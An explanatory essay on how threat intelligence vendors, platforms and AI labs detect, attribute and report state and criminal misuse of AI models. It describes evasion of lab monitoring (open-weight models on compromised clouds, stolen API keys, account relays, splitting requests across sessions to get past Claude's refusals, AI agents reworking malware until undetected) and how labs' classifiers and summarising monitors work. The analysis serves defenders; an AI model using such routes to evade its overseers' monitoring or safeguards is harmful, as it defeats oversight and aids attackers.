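# How commercial threat intelligence firms monitor the misuse of AI models

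## What commercial threat intelligence is and how it came to cover AI

Commercial threat intelligence is information about attackers that private firms collect, analyse, and sell or publish. The attackers may be criminals seeking money, government spies, or people running covert propaganda on social networks. The industry developed around computer break-ins and had little to do with AI models until February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, jointly disclosed that government hackers had been using OpenAI's models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now all publish threat reports describing malicious activity they have observed or disrupted. Much of the detailed public evidence on how states and criminals misuse AI comes from these companies, which hold the records and decide what to release.

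### What a threat intelligence firm sells

Most firms in this market are security vendors, which sell security products or investigate and clean up after break-ins (incident response). They learn about attackers from attacks on their customers. Mandiant, an American vendor that Google bought in 2022, drew on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations during 2025 for its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Other likely victims will pay for what a vendor learns from one attack. A subscription usually includes lists of attackers' known addresses and files in a form that security software can read, reports on particular groups, and some access to the vendor's analysts.

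Most buyers of commercial threat intelligence are organisations with security staff, such as banks, ministries and large industrial companies. Smaller organisations often cannot afford it. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) was the first empirical study of what customers receive. It compared the technical traces that two leading vendors supplied and found almost no overlap between the two vendors, or between either vendor and four large free feeds. Even for 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track, the overlap averaged only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent. The few traces that appeared in both vendors' feeds reached the slower one about a month after the other.

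In 14 interviews with security professionals who used paid threat intelligence, Bouwman and colleagues found that poor coverage bothered customers little. They wanted to save their analysts' time, and they judged vendors by rules of thumb. The study is small and predates the reporting on AI misuse, but if buyers tolerate gaps in coverage, vendors have little commercial reason to close them. The same weak incentive could leave gaps in their monitoring of AI misuse.

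Firms also publish some of their findings for free. These reports let other defenders search their own networks for the same intruder, and show prospective customers how good the firm's investigators are. Google places an invitation to book a product demonstration beside its free reports on AI misuse. AI labs (companies that develop AI models and give others access to them) report on abuse of their own products. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was publishing because it had a responsibility to disclose, and that it hoped other developers would recognise similar patterns on their own services. Those are sensible reasons, but a company also benefits from being seen to catch criminals.

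### The vocabulary, through an invented phishing campaign

Suppose thirty employees of a shipping insurer receive an email about an overdue invoice. Its link leads to a page that imitates the insurer's login screen, and two of them type in their passwords.

The first evidence is recorded before anyone looks for it. The mail filter has logged the sender, time and link of every message, and the login system has logged two sign-ins from a country where the insurer has no staff. These logs are telemetry, which is data that a product or service records automatically about its own use.

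An analyst goes through the telemetry and pulls out the domain of the fake page, the network address of the server behind it, and the hash of a file attached to some of the emails (a short fingerprint that software computes from the file's contents). These are indicators of compromise (IoCs), technical traces that others can use to look for the same attacker. A second insurer can search its logs for them the same afternoon. But they go out of date, because a new domain costs a few dollars and almost any change to a file gives it a different hash.

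The attacker's habits last longer. This one registers lookalike domains a few days before using them, poses as a supplier, prefers stealing passwords to planting malware, and then searches the mailboxes for policies that cover ships in war zones. Analysts call these behaviours tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. Changing them takes far more effort than registering a new domain, because the attacker has to learn to work differently.

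AI may be shortening the life of indicators still further. Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get round detections faster than defenders write them. This is evidence from only one operation, but if many attackers worked this way, lists of hashes, a staple of the paid product, would be worth less.

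Attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, comes last and is the least certain part. In the invented case, the vendor notices that the same server hosted a campaign against a port authority six months earlier, and that the sign-ins fall within office hours in one time zone. It states with moderate confidence that one group ran both campaigns, and gives that group a label. The group is now a threat actor, meaning a person or group that carries out malicious activity and is often known only by such a label. The vendor may never learn its members' real names. Each firm uses its own labels. Anthropic numbers its groups with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and noted that its evidence on the Russian operators was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian espionage group.

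If the vendor also concludes that the thieves work for a government, or in its interest, it will call them a state-linked actor. The term is loose and can cover an army unit, a contractor or a volunteer. Here the case would rest mainly on which documents the thieves took. They ignored payment data and took war-risk policies, which might interest a navy but also a rival insurer, so a careful vendor would call the link "suspected".

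### Three kinds of company with evidence

The attacker might also use AI, with a chatbot drafting the invoice email in good English and a false recruiter profile on a professional network helping to find out who handles claims. The AI lab has the account and the conversation that produced the email. The security vendor has the email as it arrived and the sign-ins that followed. The false profile is on a platform, which here means any social network, messaging service or other online service where an operation's content or accounts appear. Both platforms and AI labs employ trust-and-safety teams to detect and remove abuse. Each of the three companies could write a threat report on this campaign, but the reports would have few facts in common.

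In 2024, OpenAI found that Stoic, an Israeli company, was using OpenAI's models to write and edit articles and comments, and to invent biographies for fake accounts. The comments were posted on Instagram, Facebook and X. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, banned Stoic and sent it a cease and desist letter, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Attackers also move between AI companies. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI wrote that threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one AI model.

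Google is all three kinds of producer. It develops the Gemini models, sells security products and Mandiant's investigations, and runs platforms such as YouTube and the Google Play app store. Its in-house investigators, the Google Threat Intelligence Group, drew on Mandiant's incident response, Gemini and their own research for the May 2026 issue of their *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

The group's work on PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, involved all of these roles. The security vendor ESET found the malware first and reported that it sent requests to Gemini to stay on a victim's phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group analyzed the malware and found further uses that ESET did not report. Google then disabled the assets behind the activity and found no app containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play. Few other companies could have done all of this without asking others for data.

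### From APT1 to the AI reports

The model for this kind of publication dates from 19 February 2013, when Mandiant, then independent, released a report on a group it had labelled APT1. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the trade's term for a skilled intruder who stays for months or years. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) announced evidence tying the group to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, a timeline of economic espionage against 141 victims since 2006, and 3,000 indicators that worked with both Mandiant's free tools and the products it sold.

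The report was unusual because it directly blamed the Chinese military. Researchers had hinted for years that Chinese actors were behind such intrusions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?*. China dismissed the report as groundless. Three years earlier, Mandiant had written that there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved. The 2013 report attributed this change of view to details from hundreds of investigations, in a passage reproduced in Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"*. The full text of Mandiant's *APT1* included an appendix on how the firm tells one group from another, and digital appendices of domains, file hashes and certificates.

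A private company, drawing largely on break-ins at its customers, had accused a named unit of a foreign army and published traces of the unit's activity for anyone to use. Other firms had been following the same people under other names. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists six names, including Comment Crew, Comment Panda and Byzantine Candor.

In the years after Russian operatives posed as Americans on social networks during the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook and Twitter began to publish notices about the covert networks they removed. Threat reporting had mostly dealt with hacking, and these notices extended it to propaganda. This is one reason why AI labs now report on both. Some investigators also moved from platforms to AI labs, including Ben Nimmo, who investigated covert networks at Meta and then at OpenAI.

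On 14 February 2024, Microsoft, a threat intelligence vendor, and OpenAI, an AI lab, jointly disclosed that five groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models. The groups had mostly used them for routine tasks such as translation, looking up public information and fixing code. Microsoft was tracking the groups, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Microsoft also proposed categories for AI-assisted techniques.

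OpenAI turned this into a series. In its next report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (30 May 2024), OpenAI stated that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audience. According to KQED, Nimmo explained that AI helped with volume and translation but not with distribution, which remained the hard part. Another report followed that October, and OpenAI published collections of cases in February, June and October 2025 and in February 2026.

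OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covered influence operations of Chinese origin. One had apparently targeted OpenAI itself with false claims that ChatGPT user data had leaked. OpenAI was therefore both investigator and target, which is awkward even when the facts are right.

OpenAI has gone on publishing since June, mostly in shorter reports on one or two cases:

- In one *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* report, OpenAI described banning a network of accounts that very likely ran scams from around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have linked to scam compounds and human trafficking.
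- On 25 August came *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), about a sham think tank with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia.
- An entry dated 30 September on OpenAI's *Security* news page concerns a campaign of model distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
- The most recent is *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, of 8 October, on one Russian and one Iranian operation. In the Russian one, as Antoniuk (2026) explained in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, a fake research centre hired people in Latin America who apparently had no idea whom they were working for.

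The August case shows how much a lab's report can depend on material from outside the lab. OpenAI began with social media posts that ChatGPT had generated, which led its investigators to the think tank's website, whose articles OpenAI's models had not written. They checked a sample of 36 articles that the site linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online. Anyone could have done that check with a search engine, but only OpenAI could have connected the site to accounts that very likely originated in Russia and took their instructions in Russian.

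Google's series began in January 2025 with an analysis of how attackers were misusing Gemini, and took its present name that November. The November issue, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), reported the group's first sighting of malware that calls on a language model while it is running. One specimen, which Russian military hackers used against Ukraine, relied on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so Google was already reporting on misuse of other companies' models. Further issues came out in February and May 2026. In the May issue, the group said it had caught criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. It had high confidence that an AI model had helped them develop the exploit, because the code had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. It did not believe that the model was Gemini.

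Anthropic published its first report on the misuse of its models in March 2025. Its second, in August 2025, covered a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware. The third, in November 2025, described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks with considerable autonomy. The fourth came out on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

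That report covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, biological misuse and distillation. Anthropic warned that these were its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. They therefore don't show how common any kind of misuse is, and the same is true of any series whose publisher picks the cases.

Google published two more issues, on 8 September and 16 November 2026. In the latest, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers moving from simple prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work together autonomously, and it covered other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini.

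## What AI labs, security vendors and platforms can each see

Suppose the thieves who attacked the shipping insurer use AI for more than the invoice email. They also ask the chatbot which insurers cover ships in war zones, and have it invent a career for their fake recruiter, fix the code of the fake login page and summarise the several thousand documents they copy. Almost all of these steps leave a record with some company, but the records are split among several companies.

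| Stage | AI lab | Security vendor | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | The questions, the account, its payment details and network address | Nothing | Nothing |
| Finding the claims staff | The request for a recruiter's life story | Nothing | The false profile, whom it contacted and who replied |
| Preparing the email and login page | Every draft and correction | Perhaps a newly registered lookalike domain | Nothing |
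| Sending the email | Nothing | The message, its sender and its link | The sending account, if the thieves used webmail |
| Signing in and copying documents | Nothing, unless an AI agent does the copying | Sign-ins, searches and downloads | Nothing |
| Reading the stolen documents | Their contents, if the thieves upload them | Nothing | Nothing |

The table assumes, generously, that the insurer is the vendor's customer, the thieves use one lab's model through their own account, and the lab keeps its records. In real operations, at least one of these assumptions is often false.

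### Intentions, outcomes and agents

AI labs can see an operation before it has a victim. An espionage group with suspected links to China tried to use Gemini to design a framework for automated break-ins but got no further, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Security vendors could not have reported this from their customers' networks, because no attack had reached those networks yet.

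A lab has a much harder time learning how misuse turned out, because its records contain whatever the user typed, true or false. Criminals who had broken into an energy company said they could control the current in electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes, and Anthropic reported this only as their claim. An incident responder working at the energy company could have tested it.

AI agents can act on other computers as well as answer questions. When attackers use them to steal data, the lab whose model they use has a log of the theft, which previously only the victim or its security vendor could have. In the Russian espionage operation described earlier, the attackers had AI run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, so Anthropic could identify more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted. In another case, a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters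 extortion gang collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

Other companies can still see parts of such operations. The Russian group also tampered with guest WiFi at hotels so that guests' devices connected to its servers. Microsoft had already described this method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic's records showed it alongside the same group's phishing and theft of drone technology. The group also took over WhatsApp accounts by linking its own devices to them, and copied the conversations in bulk. WhatsApp can record that a new device has joined an account, but it cannot read the messages because they are encrypted.

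### Google as lab, vendor and platform

Google's tracker comes closest to filling all three columns of the table. In the May 2026 issue, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT27, a Chinese espionage group, had used Gemini to help write software for managing a fleet of devices. The code supported routers and mobile hotspots and would send traffic through three devices in a row, where an ordinary virtual private network uses one. From this, the investigators inferred that the network was probably meant to disguise where attacks come from. The evidence came from Gemini, and the equipment might not have been used against a victim yet.

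Mandiant's incident responders supplied cases that began with victims. A criminal group had harmed several of their clients by tampering with open-source software, including a popular tool for connecting to several AI models. In the September issue, Mandiant reported that an attacker had used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. Some of the traffic came from the first victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate. A responder who gets far enough into a case like this can learn roughly what the attacker asked the AI to do, even though the responder can't search the service where the conversation took place.

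The tracker's third input is the group's own research. For example, analysts found videos from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian propaganda campaign, on the open internet. The videos paired genuine news footage with a false voiceover that sounded enough like the real journalist to suggest that AI had cloned the voice.

Even Google struggles to combine these views. Its investigators found influence operators using Gemini to draft articles and other material, but had not found any of it in circulation. The operators may never have posted it, in which case the number of accounts is a poor measure of harm. Or they may have edited it and posted it on services Google does not run, in which case Google missed what reached the public. OpenAI did better with the sham Russian think tank because it started from published posts and traced them back to the accounts.

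### Inferring AI use from outside

A security vendor that doesn't run the model has to infer its use from what attackers leave behind. The strongest evidence is malware that itself contacts a model. PROMPTSTEAL, Russian malware that used an Alibaba model, posed as an image generator while sending requests to Hugging Face, which hosts models from many developers. Google Threat Intelligence Group could establish this by examining the program, without access to the attackers' accounts.

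Code that a model wrote in advance is harder to recognise. Google based its judgement about the criminals' exploit on features such as its textbook formatting and invented severity score. It used similar evidence in analysing two malware families that Russian-linked hackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. CANFAIL contained comments noting that certain blocks of code did nothing, which a model might write if asked for filler. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, apparently to hide its real purpose among harmless activity.

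These signs of AI-generated code are convincing, but an attacker can remove the best of them by deleting the comments. Vendors therefore tend to catch careless users of AI and miss those who clean up their code. A fragment of generated code also doesn't usually show which model wrote it, so the vendor may not know which lab to ask.

### One group, seen by Proofpoint, Volexity and OpenAI

Two vendors and a lab have published accounts of the same Chinese espionage group. Proofpoint, a vendor best known for filtering email, published first. In July 2025, its *Phish and Chips* described three Chinese state-sponsored groups that had been attacking Taiwan's semiconductor industry. One of them, UNK_DropPitch, had posed as a fictitious investment firm and emailed analysts at large investment banks who followed that industry. Proofpoint uses the prefix UNK for groups it has not watched long enough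 to give a permanent number.

Proofpoint based its report, which doesn't mention AI, on emails, malware and servers. Its researchers noticed that some of the servers had names referring to Elliot Alderson, the hacker in the television series *Mr. Robot*. By searching for similar names, they found more servers, several of which the group later used against American universities and think tanks. They also found typing errors in the commands the attackers sent to infected machines, and concluded that a person was probably entering them by hand.

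Volexity (2025), an American security vendor, detected phishing campaigns against several of its customers from June 2025 by a group it called UTA0388. The malware was a successor to the program Proofpoint had found, and Volexity noted the overlap between the two groups. The emails came in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German, from invented researchers at invented institutions. Some were odd in ways a human author would probably have noticed. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* lists a message in three languages and strange files packaged with the malware.

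Volexity concluded, with medium confidence, that the group had used "automation, LLM or otherwise" (an LLM is a large language model) to write and send some messages with little or no human oversight, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025). The caution is justified because a badly made mail-merge script can also produce incoherent emails, and an email can't prove how much attention its sender paid. A later summary by Eventus Security adds that some documents carried the mark of python-docx, a programming library that chatbots often use to create Word files. Many ordinary office scripts use it too, so the mark is weak evidence on its own.

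OpenAI could see the users' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with both vendors' descriptions. At least one account's registration email had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Some of the code the users worked on resembled the malware the vendors had analysed. The users asked for phishing emails in English, Chinese and Japanese, then came back to adjust the tone and add references to particular institutions. But they left implausible contact details in the signatures, the same sort of mistake that made Volexity suspicious at the receiving end.

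So Volexity was right that a language model had helped to write the group's phishing emails. It is still unclear whether, as Volexity also suggested, the group sent messages with hardly anyone checking them. The users OpenAI saw were editing their text, though not very well. But they were also researching how to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI could not tell whether they had gone ahead or which model they had used. OpenAI did not list French or German among the languages it saw. Its list may be incomplete, or the French and German emails may have come from another model or from accounts that OpenAI never found.

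The two accounts were also not entirely independent. OpenAI's report came out earlier in the same week as Volexity's but already used Volexity's names for the group and its malware, so OpenAI had probably seen some of Volexity's work first. OpenAI's chat logs are still separate evidence of what the group asked ChatGPT to do, but the two reports are poor evidence that each company would have found the group alone.

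The three accounts suggest that AI gave the group fairly modest help. OpenAI found that its models had saved the group time on emails and routine code but had given it no new offensive ability. The typing errors Proofpoint reported are consistent with this, since they suggest that a person was at the keyboard once the group was inside a network. The errors date from the spring, though, and the group may have changed its methods since.

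### Misuse that the records miss

DeepSeek was one way for the group to leave OpenAI's field of view. Attackers have several others.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, in which case its developer sees no prompts, account or payment. Attackers can also run one on someone else's computer. Google suspects that UNC6508, a group it links to China, installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which kept its prompts away from the monitoring on commercial AI services. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* points out that detection then falls largely on the victim. Models need a lot of computing power, so a victim that monitors its cloud usage might notice one. If the group had used its own hardware, the victim would have had no unusual usage to notice, and a security vendor would have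 to look for traces in the emails or malware the model produced.

Hosted open-weight models fall in between. PROMPTSTEAL's requests went through Hugging Face, which was in a position to record them, though it had not made the model.

Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes a group linked to China that used more than one model to write attack scripts, draft phishing emails and fix errors. Each lab sees only part of such an operation, and a request to fix an error may look like any other programmer's question. OALABS Research saw more of a different hacker's work because someone gave it a copy of his working directory. According to Lawfare, he had used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. An attacker's own files can reveal an entire operation, whichever models he used, but investigators get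 them only by luck or by seizing a machine.

**Stolen API keys.** An API key is a password that lets a program use a model and charges the use to the key's owner. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole several from their victims' software suppliers and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The name and payment details on the account, which usually help the lab identify a user, lead to a victim instead of the attacker. To detect the misuse, the lab has to notice that an established customer is behaving strangely.

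Sometimes the attacker also creates the account. In one intrusion, Google found that someone had used a stolen access token to enter a company's cloud environment, switch on its AI services and request more computing power. To the provider, this could easily have looked like a customer expanding its business.

**Resellers and relays.** Criminals also buy access to AI models. Google found that average prices for stolen AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled during 2026, according to Mitchell. One supplier is UNC6780, the group behind the tampering with open-source software. It collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Other sellers conceal where their AI comes from. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported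 that the sellers of Xanthorox advertised the toolkit as purpose-built for attacks, but it ran on open-source tools and public models such as Gemini. Its buyers might have believed that no mainstream lab could see what they typed.

Relay software has a similar effect. It puts several accounts, often at different labs, behind a single connection, which can make one person look like dozens of customers or dozens of people look like one. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a Chinese espionage group use a relay to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another tried to use a script that opens premium accounts and cancels them at once, so that losing an account to a ban would matter little. Google recommends that labs look for the network infrastructure that relays use, and says such data has helped its own disruptions. This probably works against the better-known services. But Google can describe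 only the cases in which concealment failed, so they give little idea of how often it succeeds.

AI labs offer some business customers an arrangement, usually called zero data retention, under which the lab does not store prompts and answers after it has replied. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. Automatic filters can still check each request as it passes and may block an obviously malicious one. However, investigators tend to start with an email address or a piece of malware and search weeks of old conversations, which the lab does not have for these customers. It also has no record of the conversations of a thief who uses such a customer's stolen key. Labs may also lack logs when customers reach their models through another company's cloud service, because the cloud provider may hold the logs instead.

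Security vendors learn most from the organisations that pay them. The two vendors that Bouwman and colleagues studied wrote mainly about threats to governments, armed forces and banks, which probably make up much of their customer base. Civil society groups came third, although few could afford the subscription, so vendors do see some attacks on non-customers. If an AI-assisted attack hits a small firm that no vendor protects, the AI lab may have the only record of it, if one exists.

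### How far vendors' lists overlap

Researchers have compared vendors' lists of indicators of compromise to find out how much these limits matter. If two vendors each see most attacks, their lists should mostly overlap. These studies cover ordinary hacking, and no comparable study exists for AI misuse.

Commercial threat intelligence licences forbid customers from sharing the data, so independent researchers rarely see it. Bouwman and colleagues got access through a team member who worked as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. The material covered 2013 to 2018 and included 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators. The researchers matched the vendors' different names for the same attackers, using a table that the security researcher Florian Roth maintains, and identified 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track.

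The average overlap of 2.5 to 4.0 per cent came mostly from a handful of those groups. The highest overlap for any group was 21 per cent, for network addresses. Over five months in 2018, across all the topics the customer subscribed to, 13 per cent of one vendor's indicators also appeared in the other's much larger list, while only 1.3 per cent of the larger list appeared in the smaller one. The researchers counted indicators as matching even when they were up to 360 days apart, so a stricter rule would have given lower figures. The one-month delay is uncertain because it is based on only the 44 indicators that both vendors listed.

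Other comparisons have also found little overlap between feeds. Pinto's *Data Driven Threat Intelligence Metrics On Indicator Dissemination And Sharing* (2015) found that about 96 to 97 per cent of domains, and between 82 and 95 per cent of network addresses, appeared on only one of the lists examined. In the largest academic study, *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 feeds of network addresses and 8 of file hashes, some free and some paid. For four of the six categories of threat, more than 97 per cent of addresses appeared on only one feed. The pattern was much the same in data they had collected two years earlier.

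Low overlap between vendors' indicators has two possible explanations. Each vendor may be catching a small fraction of attacks. Or the attackers may use fresh domains and files for each victim, so two vendors with different customers would collect different indicators even if both were tracking the group well. Proofpoint and Volexity both found the group behind the Taiwan campaigns, regardless of how much their indicator lists overlapped. Indicator overlap therefore probably understates how many groups two vendors both know about.

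Li and colleagues tested the feeds' coverage directly for one kind of activity, scanning, in which a machine probes huge numbers of addresses for a way in. They used a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so the telescope picks up almost any machine that scans indiscriminately. In three months it recorded more than 20 million scanning addresses. All the scanning feeds together contained under 2 per cent of them, and only about 10 per cent of those that had probed more than 10,000 addresses. The feeds' entries were mostly accurate, since 85 per cent of them also appeared in the telescope's data.

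A request to an AI model goes to one company and nobody else receives a copy, so no independent list of misuse is nearly complete. The remaining option is to estimate the total from incomplete lists.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists have long estimated fish populations from partial catches. They net some fish, mark them, put them back and net again later. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the whole population they marked the first time.

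The same reasoning works for lists of cases. Suppose that firm A knows of 200 cases of AI misuse, firm B knows of 150, and 6 cases are on both lists. Firm A therefore has 6 of B's 150 cases, or 4 per cent. If B's list is a fair sample of all cases, A should also have about 4 per cent of all cases. A has 200, so the total is 200 divided by 0.04, or 5,000. In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ cases that share m:

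N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 200 × 150 / 6 = 5,000

Together the two firms know of 344 different cases, so they would be missing about 93 per cent of the total. The estimate is very sensitive to the small number of cases they share. It would be 10,000 with 3 shared cases and 2,500 with 12, and either number could easily occur by chance.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that a case on A's list is as likely as any other to be on B's. Suppose A tells B about 24 cases that B would have missed. B's list grows to 174, the number of shared cases rises to 30, and the formula now gives 200 × 174 / 30 = 1,160. The estimate has fallen by more than three quarters, though the amount of misuse hasn't changed. Some of the feeds in Li and colleagues' study might have had this problem. On one feed of password-guessing attacks, 93 per cent of the entries were also on another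 feed, though the researchers couldn't establish whether anyone had copied them.

Two firms' lists of attackers can overlap heavily even if the firms share no information, because some attackers are clumsy enough for everyone to catch while others are so careful that hardly anyone does. An estimate of the total number of attackers based on that overlap will mostly leave out the careful ones.

Dependence can also push the estimate up. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, half in Europe and half in Asia. Firm A catches 38 per cent of the European cases and 2 per cent of the Asian ones, while Firm B catches 28 per cent of the Asian cases and 2 per cent of the European ones. Their lists again hold 200 and 150 cases, and on average they will share about seven. The formula then gives more than 4,000 cases, because the firms were mostly looking in different places. Failing to match names also raises the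 estimate. If A lists UNK_DropPitch, B lists UTA0388 and nobody notices that they are the same group, the shared count is one too low.

In the figures from Bouwman and colleagues for 2018, the 44 indicators on both vendors' lists made up 13 per cent of one list and 1.3 per cent of the other, so the lists held roughly 340 and 3,400 indicators. The formula then implies a total of about 26,000, of which the two vendors together had around 14 per cent. But the vendors had different customers, and attackers may have used different domains against each group, so the true total could be a good deal lower.

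With a third list, C, an analyst can check whether lists A and B overlap more than their separate overlaps with C would predict. This can't rule out a dependence shared by all three lists, such as every firm catching the same clumsy attackers.

If two AI labs tried this with their own cases, the overlap would be skewed in both directions. Labs warn each other about particular accounts, which raises it, but many of their users presumably stick to one company's model, which lowers it. The labs would also need complete lists, and their threat reports contain only the cases they chose to publish. Finally, the formula can count only cases that had some chance of being on both lists, so it can't estimate how many people misuse open-weight models on private computers, where neither lab could detect them.

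## How a flagged account becomes a named actor

An AI lab receives far more conversations than its staff could read, so software does most of the detection, and investigators then examine the suspicious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the web page of the team that does this work, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. In practice, Anthropic does not follow this order strictly. It has banned people it could not identify and left names out of some of the cases it published.

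### What sets off an investigation

Many cases begin with a classifier, a model that scores requests for signs of prohibited use and can block them. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Staff kept investigating after the block because the application oddly described civilian researchers doing the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

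Other investigations begin with tips from outsiders. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that researches the Russian mercenary company Wagner, led Anthropic to a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who was using Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station. The project says Wagner created and funded the station. Its researchers also independently confirmed who was involved, which a lab can seldom do from its own records. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that was producing political tweets in batches of exactly 50.

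Misuse is hardest to detect when each conversation looks harmless. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each exchange read like ordinary role play, and nothing in the chats showed that the apps had falsely promised their users real people. In another case, a procurement manager buying goods for Russian defence customers asked Claude for price requests, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Thousands of honest clerks make the same requests every day.

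Splitting up the work also helps attackers get past safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic found that Claude's safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into small tasks across separate sessions.

### Searching conversations that few staff may read

To catch misuse spread over many conversations, a lab has to examine them together without letting its staff browse through users' private material, such as medical worries and unfinished novels.

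Anthropic described one tool for this in *Clio* (2024). Clio has a model summarise conversations and group the summaries by subject. When Anthropic uses it to study how people use Claude in general, it discards small groups so that nobody can identify an individual. For safety work it keeps them, and staff can trace the results back to particular accounts. The exception makes sense because a propaganda operation with five accounts would form a group small enough to be discarded. To compensate, Anthropic lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results. The safety findings it published covered only the free and Pro versions of its chatbot, not businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

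In a second method, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. This can expose a click farm, where each request is trivial and only the volume reveals the fraud. Anthropic gives the model a description of harms to look for and also instructs it to flag plainly harmful behaviour that the description omits. People then read the conversations it flags. The summaries fall under the same access rules as the conversations. This matters because a good summary of a private conversation is nearly as revealing as the original.

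In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Who can view my conversations?* told users that only a limited number of staff could see conversation data, and only for "explicit business purposes". The phrase is broad, and users cannot check how often anyone looks. The restriction also means that investigators mostly see what the software flags, so if it overlooks a type of operation, they are unlikely to come across it by chance.

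### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent filter will mostly flag innocent people when the thing it looks for is rare. The following figures are invented, and real ones could be very different. Suppose a lab has 1 billion users, of whom 2,000 run state operations. Its filter catches 95 per cent of these operators and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other users. A second check then keeps 90 per cent of the flagged operators and 1 per cent of the flagged innocent users.

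| | State operators | Other users | Share of flagged accounts that are operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 2,000 | about 1 billion | |
| After the filter | 1,900 | about 100,000 | 1.9% |
| After the second check | 1,710 | about 1,000 | 63% |

After the filter alone, more than 98 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Reviewing every flagged account for ten minutes would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. The second check leaves the lab with a manageable list of 2,710 accounts, but more than a third of them still belong to innocent people, and the lab has missed 290 operators.

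The arithmetic is easier to follow as odds. Before any check, the odds that a given user is an operator are about 1 to 500,000. The filter is 9,500 times as likely to flag an operator as anyone else (0.95 divided by 0.0001), and the second check is 90 times as likely to keep one (0.9 divided by 0.01). Multiplying these together gives:

odds = 1/500,000 × 9,500 × 90 ≈ 1.7

That is 1.7 operators for every innocent user, as in the table. A third check as good as the second would leave 1,539 operators and about 10 innocent users. Nearly everyone on the list would then be an operator, but the lab would have missed 461 of the 2,000 operators.

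These figures assume that the checks make mistakes independently of each other. Many of the innocent users flagged by the first check would be people such as security testers breaking into their own employer's network, or journalists asking how propaganda works. A second model reading the same conversations might well mistake them for operators too. If it kept 20 per cent of the innocent users instead of 1 per cent, 20,000 of them would remain, and only about 8 per cent of the list would be operators. A useful second check therefore needs different evidence, such as payment records or the user's activity on other websites.

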